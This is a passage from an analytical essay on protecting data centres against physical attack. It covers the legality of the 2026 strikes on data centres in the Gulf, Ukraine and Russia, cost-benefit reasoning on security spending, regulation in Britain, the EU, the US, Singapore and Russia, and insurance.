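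That stage is proportionality, which makes an attack unlawful if the commander should expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects that are excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Commanders must also do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose methods that reduce harm to civilians. Legality depends on what they could reasonably have known beforehand, so a low death toll does not make an attack lawful.

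Suppose an army runs its supply software in a shared data centre that also holds a hospital's records. If the army has no copy elsewhere, destroying the site might cripple its deliveries for weeks, giving the attacker a considerable advantage. If the army can switch to another site in ten minutes, that advantage almost disappears, and any harm to patients becomes much harder to justify. But if the hospital also has a good backup, the expected civilian harm falls too.

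Lawyers disagree about how much of the civilian harm counts. A patient's death caused by a hospital losing its records clearly counts if the attacker could have foreseen it. How to weigh erased files, missed wages or a day without payments is less clear, because the rule refers to damage to objects and lawyers dispute whether data is an object.

The assessment should also include environmental damage. Burning batteries, diesel and cables release toxic smoke, and water from firefighting can carry pollutants into drains and soil. The companies' statements on the 2026 strikes cover buildings and services, so they give little indication of how much pollution there was.

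#### Lawyers on the strikes in the Gulf

Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) argues that Iran's attacks were probably war crimes. Other scholars told The Intercept (2026) that a cloud that a military runs on can become a lawful target. The two positions are compatible in principle, because the second does not settle whether the particular buildings Iran attacked were lawful targets.

The disagreement depends largely on facts that are not public. According to Fortune, the US military uses AWS for some of its work, including running Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. But this does not show that the work took place in the buildings Iran hit. Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, citing Just Security, reports that the United States normally requires providers to keep military data in the country or on US bases. Just Security's researchers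 knew of no exception for the Gulf. The Intercept reported that it was unclear whether the sites had military uses and unknown whether the strikes hindered any military.

Iran's explanation weakens its case. Its Fars news agency said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military. Taken literally, this suggests that Iran attacked to learn what role the data centres played, which it should have tried to establish first. But the phrase may be a poor translation of a claim that Iran already knew their role.

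Each attacker gave a reason, but the reasons do not all bear on the test.

| Attack | Stated reason | What matters for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf, March | The sites' role in supporting enemy forces and intelligence | Whether those buildings had a military use, which is not public |
| Bahrain, July (damage unconfirmed) | Retaliation for strikes on a nuclear power plant | Retaliation does not turn a civilian object into a military one |
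| Kyiv, September | The sites gave Ukraine's forces internet access and handled intelligence data | Whether this was true of each site, and the harm to households and other civilian users |
| Yandex, October | Response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres | Whether each site contributed to military action; retaliation alone is no justification |

Russia's stated reason for the Kyiv strikes is legally relevant, because a site that serves an army's communications can be a military objective. Its defence ministry also joked that it had given Ukrainian soldiers a "digital detox". Neither statement shows whether Russia weighed the loss of service to 100,000 households, and a claim about one company's site would not justify striking another's.

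The Yandex data centre in Sasovo occupies part of the former premises of a machine-tool plant that also serves defence enterprises, and on the day of the strike it was unclear which of the two Ukraine had aimed at. If Ukraine aimed at the plant, and the plant was a lawful target, damage to the data centre could count as incidental, and the legal question would be whether it was excessive. If Ukraine aimed at the data centre, the strike's lawfulness would depend partly on Yandex's own contribution to military action. Kyiv later described the strikes as a response to Russian attacks, which suggests that the data centre was the target.

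After the strikes, President Volodymyr Zelensky said there was less hatred on social media because there were fewer Russian bots. Cybersecurity experts had measured Russian bot traffic at 49% of its usual level. But bot traffic can include the harmless programs that search engines use to read websites, and Yandex runs a search engine. Even a real drop in hostile posts would be hard to present as a definite military advantage.

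A data centre that an armed force runs for itself would be the clearest lawful target. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation based in Lebanon, cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. A commercial operator can keep its other sites out of that category by putting military customers in separate buildings. This would give an enemy a reason to spare the civilian buildings only if that enemy respects the law.

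## Who should set the rules and pay for protection?

The owner of a data centre pays for its fences and guards, but other people bear much of the loss if it stops. In July 2022 two data centres serving an English hospital trust failed in a heatwave, and most clinical computer systems at three hospitals went down. The trust had £1.4 million in unplanned technology costs, according to the UK government policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026. That sum excludes the harm to patients whose care the failure disrupted. An attack would spread the losses in much the same way.

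### Losses that the owner does not bear

Break-even reasoning shows how this can lead to too little protection. Let *a* be the expected number of attempted attacks a year, *d* the amount by which a security measure cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *C* the measure's yearly cost. If a successful attack costs the owner *L* and everyone else *E*, the owner gains from buying the measure when

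*a* × *d* × *L* > *C*

but society as a whole gains when

*a* × *d* × (*L* + *E*) > *C*

In the earlier invented example, barriers costing $1 million a year cut an attempt's chance of success from 80% to 30%. They were worth buying for an owner with $400 million to lose if the owner expected more than one attempt in 200 years. If customers and the public would lose another $1.6 billion, the barriers are worth having for everyone together if there is more than one attempt in 1,000 years. Between those two rates, a sensible owner turns down barriers that the public would want. At one attempt in 500 years, the barriers save the owner an average of $400,000 a year and save everyone together $2 million. A public contribution of $600,000 a year would be enough to make them worthwhile for the owner.

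Operators can answer that their customers already make them take continuity seriously. Outages are also expensive for operators. Jabbour cites Uptime Institute surveys in which most operators put the cost of their latest significant outage above $100,000, and about one in five put it above $1 million. If contracts also required operators to compensate every customer in full, the two inequalities would be almost the same.

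Contracts rarely go that far. After the Strasbourg fire, contractual limits left one customer with less than €2,000 for its lost data. Patients and shoppers have no contract with the data centre. The UK government says ten operators earn 80% of the British industry's revenue, which also limits customers' choice of supplier. Commercial pressure probably works better against power and cooling failures, which many customers have experienced, than against armed attack, which hardly any have.

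The best argument against a legal mandate is that it can commit owners to the wrong measures. A list of compulsory equipment written ten years ago would probably have included fences and cameras, which cannot stop a drone. A list written in Russia now might include nets and metal frames. According to The Record, the oil company Rosneft admitted in a leaked document that many such defences could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris. Money an owner spends on complying with a poor rule cannot be spent on keeping a copy of the data in another region. A regulator can avoid this by requiring a result instead of specific equipment, but somebody then has to test whether each site achieves it.

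### Britain: a designation, and a bill to follow it

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, as Hewitt (2026) notes in *Data centres*, a briefing for members of parliament. This gave them the same status as water, energy and the emergency services in the government's emergency planning, but it did not require owners to build fences or hire guards. The government says there are still no minimum requirements for data centres' cyber security or operational resilience.

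The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend to data centres the 2018 regulations that already cover power companies, hospitals and waterworks. It would apply to sites that can supply at least one megawatt to their computers, or ten megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own needs. Owners would have to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks, and report serious incidents. Ofcom could enter and inspect sites, interview staff and impose fines. The duties would not apply to services that handle secret or top-secret government data.

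The bill was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The duties on data centres would not start as soon as the bill became law, because they depend on further regulations that ministers will write after a consultation, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*.

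Despite its title, the bill covers more than hacking. The regulations take an "all-hazards" approach, and the summary's examples include an intruder who physically damages part of a computer system. But neither government paper specifies how quickly guards should respond or what kind of attacker a site must be able to stop, so much will depend on Ofcom's code of practice. Without a defined attacker, an operator could reasonably argue that unarmed guards are proportionate because attacks are so rare.

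It is also unclear how much credit an owner would get for spare capacity elsewhere. The government defines a data centre service as providing a physical structure with a data hall, power, cooling and security. A colocation company sells that service, so its service stops if the building shuts down, even if all its customers have moved their work to other sites. The duty to keep the service going may therefore lead these companies to strengthen their buildings when a second site would protect the public better.

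The megawatt thresholds are a crude guide to a data centre's importance. Kanishka Narayan, the minister taking the bill through committee, called capacity a "proxy" and said smaller sites could be covered in part as critical suppliers if essential services rely on them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Coverage of a small but irreplaceable data centre would then depend on a regulator recognising its importance before it failed.

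The government estimates that the bill would cost less than £150 million a year across all sectors, and that data-centre outages cost customers £700 million in lost productivity in 2019. Even if data centres bore the entire cost, the bill would pay for itself by preventing a little over a fifth of such losses. Most of that benefit would come from fewer breakdowns, though the bill would also help protect against attack.

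It would be better to impose the duties soon, because stand-off distance and fire-resistant walls cost far less to include in a design than to add to a finished site. Hewitt puts Britain's data-centre capacity at about two gigawatts and reports a government estimate that the country will need around six by 2030, so developers have yet to build most of the sites that the duties would cover.

The reporting duty may be as useful as the security duty. Operators would have to send a first notice of an incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The government wants data centres to also report incidents that could have had a significant impact but did not. If Ofcom published yearly totals by cause, Britain would have much of the incident register that researchers now lack.

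Singapore's parliament has already passed a law of this kind, the Digital Infrastructure Bill of October 2026. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence. The regulator will be able to fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore.

### The European Union's gap in physical protection

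Travers Smith's *Too Big to Ignore* explains that the European Union regulates data-centre security through two directives from 2022. The NIS2 Directive deals mainly with cyber security, and the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive deals with physical threats such as sabotage, terrorism and natural disasters. Under the CER Directive, critical companies must consider fencing, barriers, perimeter monitoring and access controls, but Article 8 exempts banks, financial-market infrastructure and digital infrastructure, including data centres, from those duties. Governments can still name a data centre as critical and impose stricter national rules.

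The exemption is meant to avoid regulating the same companies twice. NIS2 lists data-centre and cloud providers among the companies it covers, and requires them to protect the physical environment of their systems as well as the software. A 2024 European Commission regulation adds requirements on perimeters, access and power supplies. EU data centres therefore have physical-security duties, but under a law written mainly to prevent hacking. NIS2 does not treat a company's in-house data centre as a data-centre service, though the company may have duties under the directive for other reasons.

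The main EU law for banks is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It makes financial firms responsible for the risks of relying on technology suppliers and requires them to test their business continuity plans. European supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. Central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds, must have a second processing site far enough away to face different risks. DORA regulates data centres largely through their customers, much as American financial regulators did after 2001. This works well when the customer is a bank with lawyers and supervisors, but it does little to protect a small business that uses the same servers.

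Some rules weaken protection, and removing them would cost little. After the March strikes in the Gulf, an insurance platform in the United Arab Emirates wanted to move its work abroad temporarily but needed a regulator's approval, because local rules required insurance data to stay in the country. Jabbour proposes "emergency data mobility", which is permission, agreed in advance, to move data across borders in a defined crisis. Governments would have to decide beforehand which countries they trusted to receive the data.

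### American law and the drone overhead

The United States has no separate critical-infrastructure sector for data centres. They fall mostly within information technology, one of 16 sectors that federal policy recognises. For most data centres, this status brings advice and shared intelligence but no required level of protection. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new standards for high-security data centres, but only for those that serve the military and intelligence agencies.

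American owners also have little legal power to stop a drone. Since 2018 the departments of justice and homeland security have been allowed to disable or destroy threatening drones at certain sites, and the defence and energy departments have similar powers at their own sites. In December 2025 Congress extended this authority to state and local police who complete federal training, but not to private guards. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a crime, and it also bans the use of jamming equipment. Owners can watch for drones, bring staff indoors and call the police.

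A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, so officers who are ten minutes away cannot use their new power in time. But there are good reasons not to give that power to every security company. Jamming can interfere with aircraft and telephones, a falling drone can injure someone, and most drones near a data centre probably belong to hobbyists, surveyors or journalists. A state could instead station trained officers at a few of the largest campuses and charge the owners for them. These officers might stop a small drone launched nearby, but they could not be expected to stop an attack like those in the Gulf.

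### Russia's threat to take over badly protected sites

Russia has put far more pressure on owners. Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 604 on 24 August 2026, after Ukrainian drones had repeatedly hit oil facilities and the warehouses of two online retailers, according to Meduza's *Putin signs decree allowing state takeover of Russian infrastructure* (2026). The decree lets the president place a business under "temporary administration" if it fails to secure critical infrastructure, breaks security requirements, takes ineffective measures against drones, or is slow to restore a site after an attack. It covers communications and any other facility the state considers important to security, the economy or public well-being, a definition broad enough to include data centres.

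The administrator receives all the owner's powers except the right to sell the property, and income from the property pays for the administrator's work. In *Russia’s President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis interprets the decree as requiring companies to arrange and pay for their own defence against drones. Owners can expect to pass some of the cost on to customers. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the Russian hosting company RUVDS, expects prices to rise in the long term, The Record reports.

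The decree gives owners who spend too little on protection a strong reason to spend more, because they could lose the whole business. But it can also punish owners for failing to do something no company can do. Terms such as "ineffective measures" are so vague that Morgan Lewis thinks even businesses that comply could be at risk. Experts quoted in *Putin signs decree allowing state seizure of businesses hit by drone strikes* (Poukhli, 2026) called the decree "hybrid nationalisation".

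Their suspicion has some basis. In about two thirds of takeovers under an earlier decree from 2023, the administrator was not the state property agency, and was often a Russian commercial group in the same line of business. A rival could therefore profit from an owner's failure. The threat of takeover may also make owners hide damage and make banks reluctant to lend them money for repairs.

Ukraine's strikes on Yandex came about six weeks after the decree, too soon to judge its effect on how sites are built. Russia's government also provides some protection itself. It has called up reservists to protect critical facilities, according to Ukrinform's *Putin orders deployment of reservists to protect ‘critical infrastructure’ from Ukrainian drones*. The defence ministry said they were meant for oil refineries and other energy sites, so data centres have to compete with refineries for the state's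 protection.

### What insurance covers

Owners can insure against part of the loss, but the cover depends on who caused the damage and why. Ordinary commercial property insurance usually pays for fire, including arson by a stranger. It normally excludes war and often excludes terrorism, for which owners can buy separate cover. Insurers avoid covering war because it can damage many insured buildings at once, which is another case of the common-cause problem. An insurer that had covered every data centre in the Gulf against war could have faced most of its claims in the same month.

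Governments help make terrorism insurance available. British insurers set up Pool Re in 1993, after bombings by the Irish Republican Army in London, and the British Treasury guarantees its debts. In the United States, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. If the US Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and the insured losses are large enough, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a set amount. Both schemes exclude war, though the American one makes a narrow exception for injured workers.

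An insurance payout can therefore depend as much on the motive as on the damage. The FBI concluded that the Nashville bombing was not related to terrorism, so a building owner whose only cover for a bomb was a terrorism policy might have received nothing. The fire at the Starlink station in Poland could be arson, terrorism or a hostile act by Russia, and a court might need years to decide which. Specialist "political violence" policies cover several of these causes together, sometimes including war, up to a fixed sum. They make disputes over the cause less likely, but insurers may raise the price or stop selling them once a war looks likely.

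When attacks are rare, insurance discounts give owners only a weak reason to improve security, because even a fair discount covers only a fraction of the cost. Suppose the owner in the earlier example expects one attempt in 1,000 years. The barriers cut the average yearly loss from $320,000 to $120,000, so an insurer that passed on the entire saving would reduce the premium by $200,000, a fifth of what the barriers cost.

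Insurers also struggle to measure a data centre's physical security, because the common certificates include nothing like the tested grade given to a safe. The American government charges insurers nothing in advance for its guarantee, so there is no upfront charge to reduce when a site becomes safer. Fire protection is easier to reward with lower premiums, because accidental fires happen often enough for insurers to learn which walls and sprinklers work.

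### Four ways to share the burden

Voluntary standards, a legal minimum, public subsidy and state defence each place the cost on different people and suit different threats.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Threats it suits | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Owners, and customers through prices | Theft, trespass and simple attacks | Owners can ignore losses that fall on others |
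| Legal minimum | Owners and customers, plus the cost of a regulator | The same threats, and any stronger attacker the rule defines | It can require the wrong measures, or burden sites that need little protection |
| Public subsidy | Taxpayers | Rare attacks that would harm the public more than the owner | It may pay companies for what they would have bought anyway |
| State defence | Taxpayers | Missiles, military drones and hostile agents | No state can defend every site, and guarding a few shows which ones matter |

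A government could subsidise protection with faster grid connections instead of cash. Hewitt describes the voluntary Data Centre Covenant, which the British government published in October 2026. Developers of "strategic" data centres get help towards a faster grid connection if they meet criteria on matters such as the environment and skills. Ministers could add a tested failover or a minimum stand-off distance to those criteria. This would cost the Treasury little, though other projects might wait longer for power.

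The arrangements can also work together. A legal minimum does little against missiles, but it could require a hospital's data centre to have a working copy outside the range of the same attack. State defence might then matter less, because an attacker would achieve less by destroying the building. The case for public protection of an AI training campus with no substitute depends on whether a long delay would harm the country or only the company.

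Voluntary standards would look adequate if unregulated sites stopped a defined attacker about as often as regulated ones in the same timed exercises. Researchers could make that comparison for colocation sites in Britain by using its one-megawatt threshold. Sites just above and just below the threshold should be similar in most other ways, so if those above it improved faster after the legal duties began, the law would be the likely reason. Researchers would have to check that developers were not building slightly smaller sites to avoid the rules.

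The case for a subsidy depends on how much outsiders lose. After a major outage, an insurer or regulator could add up the losses to customers and the public and compare them with the owner's. If outsiders lost four times as much as the owner, as in the example above, owners would not buy many worthwhile measures without a subsidy or a legal duty. If outsiders lost only a tenth as much, self-interest would give owners nearly enough reason to buy them.

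The most useful figure for state defence would be the cost of each data-centre outage that air defences prevented, compared with the price of running the same services from a safer country. Until governments can estimate this, copies abroad are easier to justify paying for than air defences around particular data centres, at least for services that can move.
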